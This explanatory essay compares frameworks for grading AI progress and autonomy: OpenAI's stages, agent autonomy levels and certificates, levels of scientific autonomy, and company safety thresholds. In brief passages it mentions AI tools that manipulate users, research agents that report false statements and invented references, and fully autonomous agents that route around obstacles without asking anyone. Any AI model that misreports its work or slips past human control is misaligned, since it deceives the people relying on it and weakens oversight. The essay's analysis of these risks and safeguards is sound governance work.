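- **Work.** The charter's "most" means just over half of economically valuable work. Being 80% of the way to half would mean outperforming people at about 40% of it. Economists could at least try to measure this, for example by adding up the wages paid for each kind of work.
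- **Breakthroughs.** OpenAI might have solved four-fifths of the problems on some internal list. Researchers often discover new problems while solving old ones, so the list could grow.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also put progress at 80%. He said the models were smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world", according to *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (2026). On his account, most of what remains is agency and finding ways to use the models. Altman's talk of further breakthroughs, by contrast, suggests that the models themselves still need work.

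At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, Brockman said, "Welcome to the AGI era." In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads this as a claim about how people will look back on the period. OpenAI had not announced that Astra had passed a test for AGI. Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI" because the public evidence didn't show that it was better than people at most economically valuable work.

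### The case for five plain stages

Altman told developers in 2024 that OpenAI was trying to stop talking about AGI in general terms because the word had come to mean too many things. The five stages were a sensible replacement. An employee or investor doesn't need to know what a percentile is to understand that OpenAI has built a chatbot, wants it to reason better and will then let it act. Each stage also suggests a kind of product, so the list helps explain what the company plans to work on.

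The five stages were also a forecast that could have proved wrong, and outsiders could check it years sooner than a vague promise of AGI within the decade. OpenAI told its staff in July 2024 that reasoners would come next and agents after them, and both arrived within seven months.

The list is less useful for explaining how OpenAI divides its effort. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman named two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems, and said OpenAI lacked the computing power to pursue both fully. The assistant belongs mainly to stage 3, while solving hard problems belongs to stages 2 and 4. OpenAI is working on both at once and has to divide its computing power between them, which a numbered sequence doesn't show.

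## Levels of autonomy for AI agents

OpenAI's third stage covers every system that can take actions, from a program that books one table to an assistant that works for days. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang divide that range into five levels according to what the user does while the agent works. The user is an operator at level 1, a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5. They place OpenAI's Operator agent at level 2.

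The tool-to-agent table in Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI also describes how people and AI divide the work, but it links each step to the capability likely to make it possible. Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that a very capable model can be useful at all five levels and developers should choose the level deliberately.

### One request at five levels

The example varies only the level of autonomy, to show that the level is a choice. The agent runs on a model that can operate a computer through its screen, and it can browse the web, run code and write documents. The user shares the computer with it and asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

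| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | Suggests search terms, summarizes reports on request, completes lines of code | Plans and runs the whole project |
| 2: Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarizes reports | Edits the plan, analyzes the data, takes over any task at will |
| 3: Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking which literature to explore and whether its sources are reliable | Comments, requests changes, pauses the agent |
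| 4: Approver | Chooses the sources, the data and a report format | Supplies passwords, approves or rejects the format |
| 5: Observer | Produces the finished report with code and charts | Reads the activity log, can shut the agent down |

When an agent writing a report finds an article behind a login page, its response depends on its level of autonomy. At level 2, it tells the user, who decides whether the article is worth getting. At level 4, it asks for a password and skips the article if it doesn't get one. At level 5, it finds another way to finish the report without asking anyone.

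Level 1 suits expert work where mistakes have serious consequences, and people who want to practice a skill. Level 4 suits jobs with many decisions that don't matter much individually, but a bored user may approve everything without reading it.

The levels combine how often the agent asks for input with what controls the user has, and these can vary independently. At level 3 the user may have no way to take over or edit the agent's work directly, while at level 5 the only control is the off-switch. A coding agent that works all night without asking a question therefore doesn't meet the definition of level 5 if the programmer could have interrupted it and given it new instructions.

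Autonomy is also separate from agency, as the unattended calculator agent shows, so a company worried about an agent can change either one. Removing the report-writing agent's ability to run code would limit what it can do at every level of autonomy. Making it ask for approval would move it from level 5 to level 4 without taking away any of its tools.

### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose "autonomy certificates" that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government agency or the nonprofit METR, along with evidence that the agent never exceeds a given level. That body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so a developer who added a new tool would have to renew the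 certificate.

Certificates could help engineers combine agents from different companies. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while level 5 agents might communicate so rarely that nobody could steer them. Testers could also use certificates to decide what to examine. For a level 5 agent, they might concentrate on long-term planning, and for a level 3 agent, on how it decides when to consult the user.

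A lower level doesn't always mean less danger. In one of the essay's examples, a level 5 agent can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent can't. If the level 4 agent needs only a single click of approval, the two are about equally risky.

### Finding the level by adding help

The essay suggests that a certifier check an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI system is available to help while the agent attempts a task. In the first round the helper does nothing. If the agent's success rate is below a threshold *T*, the helper gives approvals and rejections in the next round, then feedback, and so on down the levels until the agent reaches *T*. The kind of help it needed determines its level.

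Suppose *T* is 80% and the agent attempts the economics report 50 times per round. The agent asks its user questions, but carries on if nobody answers. These invented results compare the same agent before and after its developer installs a better model:

| Help available | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| None (level 5) | 24 of 50 (48%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Approvals (level 4) | 33 of 50 (66%) | Round not needed |
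| Approvals and feedback (level 3) | 42 of 50 (84%) | Round not needed |
| **Result** | **Level 3** | **Level 5** |

The agent has gone up two levels because its capability improved, although it still asks the same questions at the same points. The result also depends on the threshold *T*. With the old model, the agent would be level 4 if *T* were 65%, and the testers would move on to level 2 if *T* were 90%.

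Design can affect the score. If the developer had built the agent to wait for an answer, it would fail every unassisted attempt, however good the model was. The success rate in the first round therefore doesn't distinguish between failures where the agent couldn't do the job and failures where it was waiting for permission.

An agent that never asks for help and usually fails is a bigger problem. It runs without user involvement, so by definition it is level 5, but it can't be graded level 5 because it never reaches *T*. A certificate is supposed to guarantee that an agent won't exceed its stated level, so giving this agent a low grade would hide the unsupervised behavior the certificate is meant to limit.

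The essay describes the goal of the evaluation in two ways, as measuring the help an agent requests and as finding the least help it needs. The procedure measures the help needed, which depends mostly on the agent's capability. Counting requests and recording which controls the user has would better fit the essay's definition of autonomy. Much of this information would be available, since the helper is already supposed to log every interaction.

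### Thirty deployed agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) graded 30 products, as they stood on December 31, 2025, on the five levels. Most received a range of levels.

| Kind of product | Number | Usual levels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1–3 for assistants built mainly for chat | ChatGPT Agent, 2–4 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4–5 | Perplexity's Comet, 4–5 |
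| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1–2 while people design them, often 3–5 in use | HubSpot's Breeze, 1–3 in design and 5 in use |

Claude Code ranged from level 1 in its planning mode to level 4 with automatic approval on. Five of the 30 products gave users no easy way to step in once a task had started. Six business products could run agents that reacted to events such as a new email, with nobody involved in the task. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the products, but none for four others, even though those agents worked autonomously. Feng, McDonald and Zhang expect even a level 5 agent to have an off-switch.

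These counts don't show how common each level is among AI agents in general, because a product had to reach at least level 2 to be included and the index left out agents built for a single field. The graders relied on public documents and demonstrations and ran no experiments, so they didn't try the assisted evaluation. Feng also worked on the index, so it is a weak test of whether other people would assign the same levels.

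The wide ranges make it harder to use levels in law. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief, proposes its own five levels for deciding who is liable when an agent causes harm. The user would bear most of the liability at levels 1 and 2, and liability would start shifting to the developer at levels 3 and 4. The developer would bear more of it at level 5 because the user has so little control. The proposal is modeled on British law on self-driving cars, which protects the person in the car from liability while the car drives itself.

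A Claude Code user can change the level of autonomy in the middle of a job, whereas a car's occupant has little say in how the automated driving works. A court would therefore need to know which mode was on when the damage happened and who had chosen it. A certificate wouldn't help much, since it states only the maximum level. The logs of agent decisions that Interface recommends would be more useful, provided they also recorded the mode.

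### A profile of four properties

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents on four properties, each from 0 to 5. They adapt their autonomy scale from the driving levels. Efficacy combines how much an agent can affect its environment with how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim to goals the agent must break into many competing parts. Generality runs from one task to everything people can do with their minds.

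| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude scores at least as high as AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on every property. Neither Claude nor the Waymo car ranks above the other, because the car has more autonomy and efficacy but less generality. A system's profile can also change without a new model, because more tools or a different environment can raise its efficacy.

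Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade efficacy by combining the size of an agent's effects with the kind of environment it acts in, which can be simulated, mediated or physical. An agent with slight influence in the physical world scores 3, the same as one with complete control of a simulation. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the real world only through people, as when a chatbot gives advice. This leaves no clear place for an agent that deletes a company's database, because the database isn't simulated, no person carries out the deletion, and the agent doesn't touch a physical object. Many of the most useful agents now work in this kind of environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the matrix as initial guidance that needs refining.

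Matching levels between schemes is also risky. Staufer and colleagues equate level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale with level 2 on Feng's. But at Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3, the system does most tasks independently and needs people only for critical decisions, while at Feng's level 2, the user and the agent share the work throughout.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

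*Separating Capability from Permission*, a paper by ExxonMobil engineers, presents a scheme designed for reviewers at a large company. It grades capability from C1 to C5 and allowed autonomy from A1 to A5. At A1 a person starts every task, at A2 the agent only advises, and at A3 it acts under supervision. At A4 people set goals and limits in advance without approving individual steps, and at A5 they set only policy.

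Reviewers first assess capability, which caps the allowed autonomy, so a C4 agent can have at most A4. They then lower the allowed level, if necessary, until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers must redesign the system. The engineers say that Feng's scheme describes people's roles clearly but gives no comparable method for weighing real-world consequences.

They describe two systems in use at the company. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is C4 because it can plan and carry out a repair from a general goal. The company runs it at A3, with a person approving consequential actions, because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is C3 but only gives advice, at A2, because nobody can undo a mistake in equipment already installed down a well. The company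 could later change either system's permission without reassessing its capability.

The capability cap is the weakest part of the method. If the calculator agent could only do sums, it would be rated C1 and a person would have to start every task, yet leaving it to run unattended seems harmless. The engineers write that a less capable system could have more freedom within a tightly limited scope, but the cap doesn't allow this. The method also gives the whole system a single rating, although an agent may be reliable at one job and poor at another.

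### Promotion one skill at a time

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) addresses that last problem by granting autonomy separately for each skill. An agent first watches a professional at work. With the professional's permission, it then starts producing drafts, and a person reviews all of them. At the next tier, its work can take effect once a person approves it, and at the top tier it works independently under monitoring. An assistant might send appointment reminders independently but still need approval for refunds.

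For each promotion after the first drafts, the system measures how often people correct the agent's work. If they make 12 corrections in the first batch of 50, then nine, five and two in the next three batches of 50, the correction rate falls from 24% to 4%. Weber and Taneja require the latest rate to be lower than the rate three batches earlier and no higher than a fixed limit, say 5%. If the company has a validated automatic quality score, that must also be good enough. A person must still authorize the promotion. The system moves the skill down a tier without authorization when corrections rise above a limit or the requests become too unfamiliar.

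A low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend monitoring reviewers, with occasional planted checks. Another flaw in the rule, which should be easier to fix, is that an agent that makes no mistakes from the start can never be promoted, because its correction rate can't fall below zero.

Their pilot compared ways of producing good answers, using 40 to 60 prompts per condition and another AI model to score the results. It didn't test these rules, so it is still unknown whether agents promoted under them cause fewer problems.

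### Do tools stay tools?

All these schemes assume that people can keep an agent at the level of autonomy they choose. The main objection is that competition will force them to allow more autonomy, because agents are more useful when they act without waiting for people.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but it has no goal of its own. It shows a route, and the driver decides whether to take it.

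*Tools versus agents* quotes definitions in which both kinds of AI calculate which action would maximize a given quantity. A tool then explains the action, its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. Suppose someone asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it finds two plans, killing everyone or curing all diseases. A tool would present both, and the person could reject the first. An agent might start on whichever scored higher. If tools could give people most of the benefits of advanced AI, the case for building risky agents would be much weaker.

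Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. First, agents have an economic advantage. A program that suggests trades to a person can't compete with one that trades in milliseconds, and a company that needs a person for every step pays for that person's time. Second, acting makes an AI system better at thinking. A system that can choose what to read, run experiments and call other software will learn more and give better answers than one that can only process what people give it. Branwen also pointed out that tools have dangers of their own, since their answers might manipulate the user and people can misuse even a safe tool.

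Coding agents have mostly developed the way Branwen predicted, as the spread of automatic approval in Claude Code shows. Chatbots support the second point. Many now run searches and test code before answering a question, so a user may receive a plain summary, like one from Karnofsky's tool, that took the system dozens of actions to produce.

ExxonMobil's oil-field system is a counterexample, at least for now. Much as Karnofsky had in mind, it analyzes reports and recommends actions while engineers make the decisions. The company accepts somewhat slower work because mistakes are expensive and permanent. But the pressure exists there too, since according to *Separating Capability from Permission*, parts of the work may move to A3 as automatic checking improves.

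Karnofsky's distinction and the five user roles describe what developers can build, while Branwen's argument is about what will sell. Feng, McDonald and Zhang show that a developer can run the same model at level 1 or level 4, but a developer who chooses level 1 may lose customers. This is an argument for making certificates compulsory in risky fields, because a limit that applies to every company puts none of them at a disadvantage.

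### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* against building agents at the top level. The researchers, who work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, examined how giving agents more control affects 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy, such as the amount of help a user gets, but so do the risks to privacy, security and safety, and misplaced trust makes those risks worse. The researchers found no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify giving up human control completely.

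Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and realized there was no attack. The example supports keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that writes economics reports, because a false alarm there wastes only an afternoon.

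Mitchell and colleagues also mean something different by "fully autonomous". Their five levels depend on how much of a program's operation the AI model controls. At the first level, the model only produces text. At the second it chooses between paths, at the third it selects tools, and at the fourth it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth it writes and runs new code, beyond limits people set in advance.

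This can reverse the order of two agents. A coding assistant that writes a new program but runs it only after its user approves seems to belong at the top level of their table, because it can create and run code. A browser agent that clicks and types with no chance for anyone to step in is one level lower in their table, but at or near the top of Feng's scale. Ordinary coding agents routinely write and run code, so a ban based on the table alone would cover some of the most widely used agents. The condition about going beyond preset limits would probably exempt agents confined to a secure part of a computer, but the ban would then depend on how good the confinement is.

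Feng, McDonald and Zhang agree that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. Small errors can build up when nobody corrects them. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 50-step job correctly only about 36% of the time. The three researchers still see a case for level 5 in two situations.

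Full autonomy may be appropriate when human involvement makes the result worse, for example because the information is too complex for people to follow. The 1999 experiment on levels of automation, in which people and computers generating options together did worse than either alone, gives this some support, but a developer would still need similar evidence for the particular job. Full autonomy may also be appropriate when an agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions can't affect anything outside. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter, and consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its behavior is reliably aligned with what people want, and its capabilities are significantly limited.

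The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A level 5 agent in Feng's scheme still has an off-switch and an activity log, so people keep some control over it. Mitchell and colleagues object to giving up all control but support systems that let people keep some. An agent running inside a sealed simulation with a working off-switch might satisfy both groups. An agent with access to the internet and a company's bank account would be much harder to justify at level 5, because the money could be gone before anyone reads the log and switches the agent off.

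## Levels of autonomy for AI that does research

OpenAI's fourth stage, innovators, could include both a program that suggests one useful experiment and a system that runs a laboratory alone. Ross King's six levels in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* separate the two by how much of the research people still have to do. King was lead author on the papers about Adam, a robot that studied what yeast genes do. Adam chose experiments to decide between competing hypotheses, ran them with laboratory machinery, and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis.

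| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Only the calculations, searches or conversions that people request | Set the question, hypotheses and experiments, and draw the conclusions |
| 1: Task autonomy | One bounded task, such as analyzing data or finding papers | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
| 2: Workflow autonomy | Several linked tasks; may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the research and step in repeatedly to select, approve or pass on information |
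| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Chooses, runs and analyzes experiments within a fixed question and range of experiments | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4: Research-program autonomy | Forms its own subsidiary questions and hypotheses in a broad field, tests them and reports conclusions | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: Open-ended autonomy | Finds important problems, invents concepts and methods, runs long programs of research | Take no part in the discovery |

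Suppose a laboratory wants a drug against a parasite. At level 0, software calculates a molecule's weight when a chemist asks. At level 1, it ranks 10,000 compounds by how likely they are to work. At level 2, it also proposes tests, but a chemist picks which ones to run and types the results back in. At level 3, a robot tests a batch from a fixed library, learns from the results and picks the next batch itself. At level 4, the system decides to investigate how the parasite resists existing drugs, and designs the tests. At level 5, the system also chooses which parasite to target.

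Adam fits level 3 because people set its field and the experiments it could run. AlphaFold fits level 1, far below where Google DeepMind places protein folding in its autonomy table.

### Six properties to report separately

King wants researchers to report six other properties separately from the level:

- capability, or how well the system performs (Morris and colleagues call this performance)
- generality, or the range of subjects and kinds of information it can handle
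- scale, or how many hypotheses, agents, experiments and laboratories it coordinates
- reliability, or how often it makes errors and how bad they are
- scientific significance, or how much its discoveries matter
- risk, or what could happen if it fails or someone misuses it

Two drug-screening robots could both be at level 3 even if one misreads a tenth of its samples. King notes that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. The claim about level 5 is hard to reconcile with that level's definition, which includes the ability to identify important problems and produce scientific knowledge. A system that chose its own problems, worked alone for a year and found nothing of value would have complete autonomy, but it wouldn't clearly meet the definition. Removing the word "important" from the definition would reduce this conflict.

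The lower levels have a different flaw. The step from level 1 to level 2 depends more on the breadth of the work than on how independently the system does it. Level 1 covers a single bounded task, however long the system works on it alone, so a program that analyzes telescope data for a week without interruption ranks below one that does three short jobs and needs a person to step in after each.

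### Tool, analyst, scientist

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* takes its three-step ladder of tool, analyst, and scientist from earlier surveys. A tool carries out well-defined tasks under direct supervision. An analyst works within boundaries that people set, and a scientist formulates hypotheses and proposes new lines of inquiry on its own. The tool step roughly covers King's levels 0 and 1, the analyst step 2 and 3, and the scientist step 4 and 5.

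The levels don't match for a system that can generate ideas but can't test them. In one case from the roadmap, a team of AI agents designed nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against the virus that causes COVID-19. People chose the problem and ran the laboratory tests, which showed that the nanobodies bound to variants of the virus. On the short ladder, designing the nanobodies looks like a scientist's work, but the project as a whole is at King's level 2.

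The July 2026 roadmap also reports no verified case of an agent making a new discovery and confirming it by experiment from start to finish. But King credits Adam with having discovered new knowledge many years earlier through its own cycles of experiments. Both claims can be true if "from start to finish" includes choosing the problem.

### How the ZGCM-1 team graded its own agents

The researchers who built ZGCM-1, a fairly small open model, used AI agents throughout its development and then used the researchers' own scale, from L1 to L5, to grade how independently the agents had worked. At L1, AI helps with individual steps. At L2 it follows procedures that people specify, and at L3 it adapts routine work but needs approval for consequential decisions. At L4 it plans, carries out and revises the work within goals that people set, and at L5 it also chooses research goals and coordinates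 work across stages.

Nine core contributors each graded 11 kinds of task against written criteria, which produced 99 ratings. The team then assigned each task a level by consensus. This table counts the individual ratings in *ZGCM-1*:

| Task | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Assigned level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments and monitoring | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 | L4 |
| Deployment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | L4 |
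| Operator design (low-level routines for the chips) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Model evaluation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | L3 |
| Managing computing resources | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Data acquisition | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Synthetic data | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | L3 |
| Data cleaning | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | L3 |
| Training and inference software | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | L3 |
| Learning algorithm design | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | L2 |
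| Model architecture design | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | L2 |

The consensus was stricter than a majority vote would have been. Most contributors had chosen L4 for four of the tasks that the team placed at L3. Model evaluation received seven L4 ratings, as many as experiments and monitoring, but the team placed it a level lower.

The team's description of its test suite gives a plausible reason. Running the 2,503 test items was fully automatic and took two or three minutes. But when models refined the tests without people, they could repeat earlier assumptions or miss shared errors. Human experts had to settle disagreements and approve substantial changes, which fits L3.

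Agents sometimes performed above their level on a single job. For example, they examined how the storage system moved data, adjusted the training software, and substantially sped up training without human help. Training and inference software still received only L3, because the written criteria include a warning against grading a whole category by success on a narrow part of it.

The team rejected a single level for the whole workflow because the tasks ranged from L2 to L4. A single level would probably have been L3, since the 99 ratings average 3.08. L3 would have been too low for the two operational tasks at L4 and too high for the two tasks that determine what kind of model the team builds.

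These grades are contributors' opinions of their own project. One contributor gave model evaluation L1 while seven gave it L4, so they may have used the agents in different ways. The grades also don't convert directly to King's scale. An agent that runs experiments at L4 might be at King's level 3 if people set the question, or at level 4 if it formed its own questions.

### The minimum spanning tree proof

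A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network at the lowest total cost. If a company can lay cable between many pairs of towns, each at a known cost, the tree is the set of cables that links all the towns for the least money. Programmers have long had fast ways to find it, but they lacked a deterministic linear-time algorithm, which makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network.

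On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper with such an algorithm. According to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), the best earlier deterministic method took time proportional to *n* α(*n*). The practical gain is small because α stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. A linear-time method that used random choices also existed. But Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, said that finding a deterministic linear-time method had been a huge open problem for decades, and his wife Dana had spent about two years on it.

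The three researchers credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They describe their own part as carefully verifying the work, then simplifying and clarifying it. On King's scale, the stages come out very differently:

| Stage | Who did it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Posing the problem | Computer scientists, decades earlier | 0 |
| Finding the main ideas | GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 or 4 |
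| Verifying the proof | Khanna, Putterman and Song | 0 |
| Simplifying and clarifying | Khanna, Putterman and Song | 0 |

The second stage is hard to place because King's levels are mainly about experiments. The question was fixed, which suggests level 3. But nobody gave the model a list of permitted moves, and a new proof usually requires finding and proving smaller claims, which resemble the subsidiary questions of level 4. If the three researchers used AI to check individual steps, the verifying stage would be level 1.

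The project as a whole is level 2 if human checking counts as approval within the research, and level 3 or 4 if only the discovery counts. King defines level 5 by the absence of people from "the discovery process", which suggests that checking afterwards shouldn't lower the grade. Discovery and checking are harder to separate in experimental science, because repeating an experiment can be part of making the discovery.

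*Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026), from the same month, had more human direction. It concerns the lowest-weight set of connections whose removal splits a network in two. Its author had already proved a limit on how much evidence is needed to certify the answer for networks in which every pair of points is connected. GPT-6 Astra used that proof to extend the limit to all networks.

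The author got the idea for a second result from a conversation with another researcher, Paweł Gawrychowski, and asked the model to try it. Finding the ideas is at level 2 here, because a person chose the approach and passed information to the model. Claude Opus 5.5 then did most of the rewriting of the mathematics for the proof checker Lean, while GPT-6 Astra reviewed the code after each session. The rewriting is a single bounded task, so it is probably level 1, although it replaced the kind of checking that people did by hand in the spanning tree paper.

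Both papers include a statement about how the researchers used AI, without which a reader couldn't have assigned any of these levels. King proposes a stricter form of disclosure, a machine-readable record of what people and machines each contributed to every scientific claim.

### Independent work that fell short

In the spanning tree case, a model produced an excellent result with little help. Other systems that also had little help produced much weaker results.

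The AI Scientist, a 2024 system, comes up with ideas for machine-learning research, runs the code, writes a paper and puts it through simulated peer review. It fits about level 3 because it chooses and runs its own experiments inside software that people set up. King finds the insights from this kind of automation largely incremental and closely tied to the code the system started with.

Tests also show that a research agent can be free to carry out a whole project without being able to finish it. According to *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, agents that come close to experts on closed-ended scientific questions complete only a small fraction of open-ended research tasks. On some tests of reproducibility, agents were less accurate than random guessing. These results date from July 2026 or earlier, so newer agents may do better.

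Two agents can also have the same freedom, and so the same autonomy level, but do work of very different quality. Suppose a laboratory asks each to invent a better way to train a model. The best method people have found raises the model's score from 40 to 60. One agent's method raises it to 58 and the other's to 42, so the first achieves 90% of the human gain and the second 10%.

An autonomy level can still be weak evidence of quality if people gained confidence in the system before they gave it more freedom. Under Weber and Taneja's promotion rules, for example, an agent must make few mistakes before it can work alone. Companies already show some of this caution. In a study cited in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, most agents in everyday use ran only a handful of steps before a person stepped in, and the teams running them named reliability as the main obstacle. However, researchers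 may give an agent freedom just to test how well it does, in which case its level is no evidence of past performance.

These cases also don't show that AI is good at mathematics and bad at other research. Khanna, Putterman and Song had a proof worth publishing, whereas people who get nothing useful from a model on an open problem rarely write a paper about it. A benchmark includes the failures too. Mathematics does have one clear advantage, because a correct proof can be checked in full. On the day the spanning tree paper appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of another famous conjecture, both with Lean versions. Aaronson considers Lean versions a stronger guarantee of correctness than journals normally require.

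Claims about experiments are harder to check. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* describes a correction to a well-known paper on automated materials discovery. That paper's "novel" compounds were new to a prediction platform but not necessarily to science, and one had leaked into the system's training data. The correction greatly changed the work's significance but not how independently the laboratory had operated.

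An agent's account of its work can also mislead people. King warns that research agents can produce false statements, invented references and plausible hypotheses that no experiment supports. At King's level 4, a system reports its own conclusions and people review its work only at set points. Reviewers who read only the report could easily mistake an unsupported hypothesis for a discovery, so they also need the experimental data and a comparison that the agent didn't choose.

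## Capability thresholds that trigger safeguards

King wants researchers to report a system's risks separately from its autonomy level. The largest AI companies grade certain risks directly. Their safety policies name a few areas where AI could contribute to a catastrophe, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and describe how capable a model must be in each area before the company must add stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies, calls these levels "capability thresholds". A chess program that can beat any human is below all of them, but a model that is mediocre at most tasks could cross one by being very good at finding flaws in banking software.

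These levels create duties for companies, unlike OpenAI's five stages. A company that finds a model has crossed a threshold must pay for safeguards or delay a release, so it has a reason to hope the model has not.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle microbes. At biosafety level 1, students can work with harmless bacteria on an open bench. At level 4, researchers who study viruses such as Ebola typically wear sealed suits with their own air supply.

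Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are similar to biosafety levels, which describe a laboratory's precautions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that each ASL refers to the safeguards that a given capability requires. According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, models of the time needed ASL-2, while ASL-3 was for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that could do AI research autonomously. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

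Under a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model if it was far enough below the capability thresholds that ASL-2 was appropriate. If a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic could release it only after putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checking whether the model needed further safeguards.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It had not concluded that the model had crossed the capability threshold for them, but it could no longer rule that out. The model's system card, which reports Anthropic's tests, describes a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

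The thresholds have changed several times. In March 2025 Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop such weapons. It also split its AI research threshold into one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically speeding up AI progress. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, a major rewrite that dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. Version 3.1 followed on April 2, according to EgoistAI's *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*.

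Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since postponed training of the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen safety. No incident had forced the delay. But the company could also choose not to wait, which its original promise was meant to prevent.

### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

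OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded risks as low, medium, high or critical. According to Fortune (2025), the company said at the time that it would not release a model rated above medium. The April 2025 version has only two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High model as one that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could introduce unprecedented ways. OpenAI applies the thresholds separately to three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

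Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't release a model with High capability to customers until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability needs safeguards while it is still in development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because thieves could steal the model or it could do damage from inside the company.

Under the looser 2025 version, OpenAI would consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a competitor had already released something similar. The exception for critical-risk models lets the least careful company set the standard for the others. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, also criticized OpenAI for not yet having worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained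 the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, alongside a new document explaining how its practices fit California and EU law.

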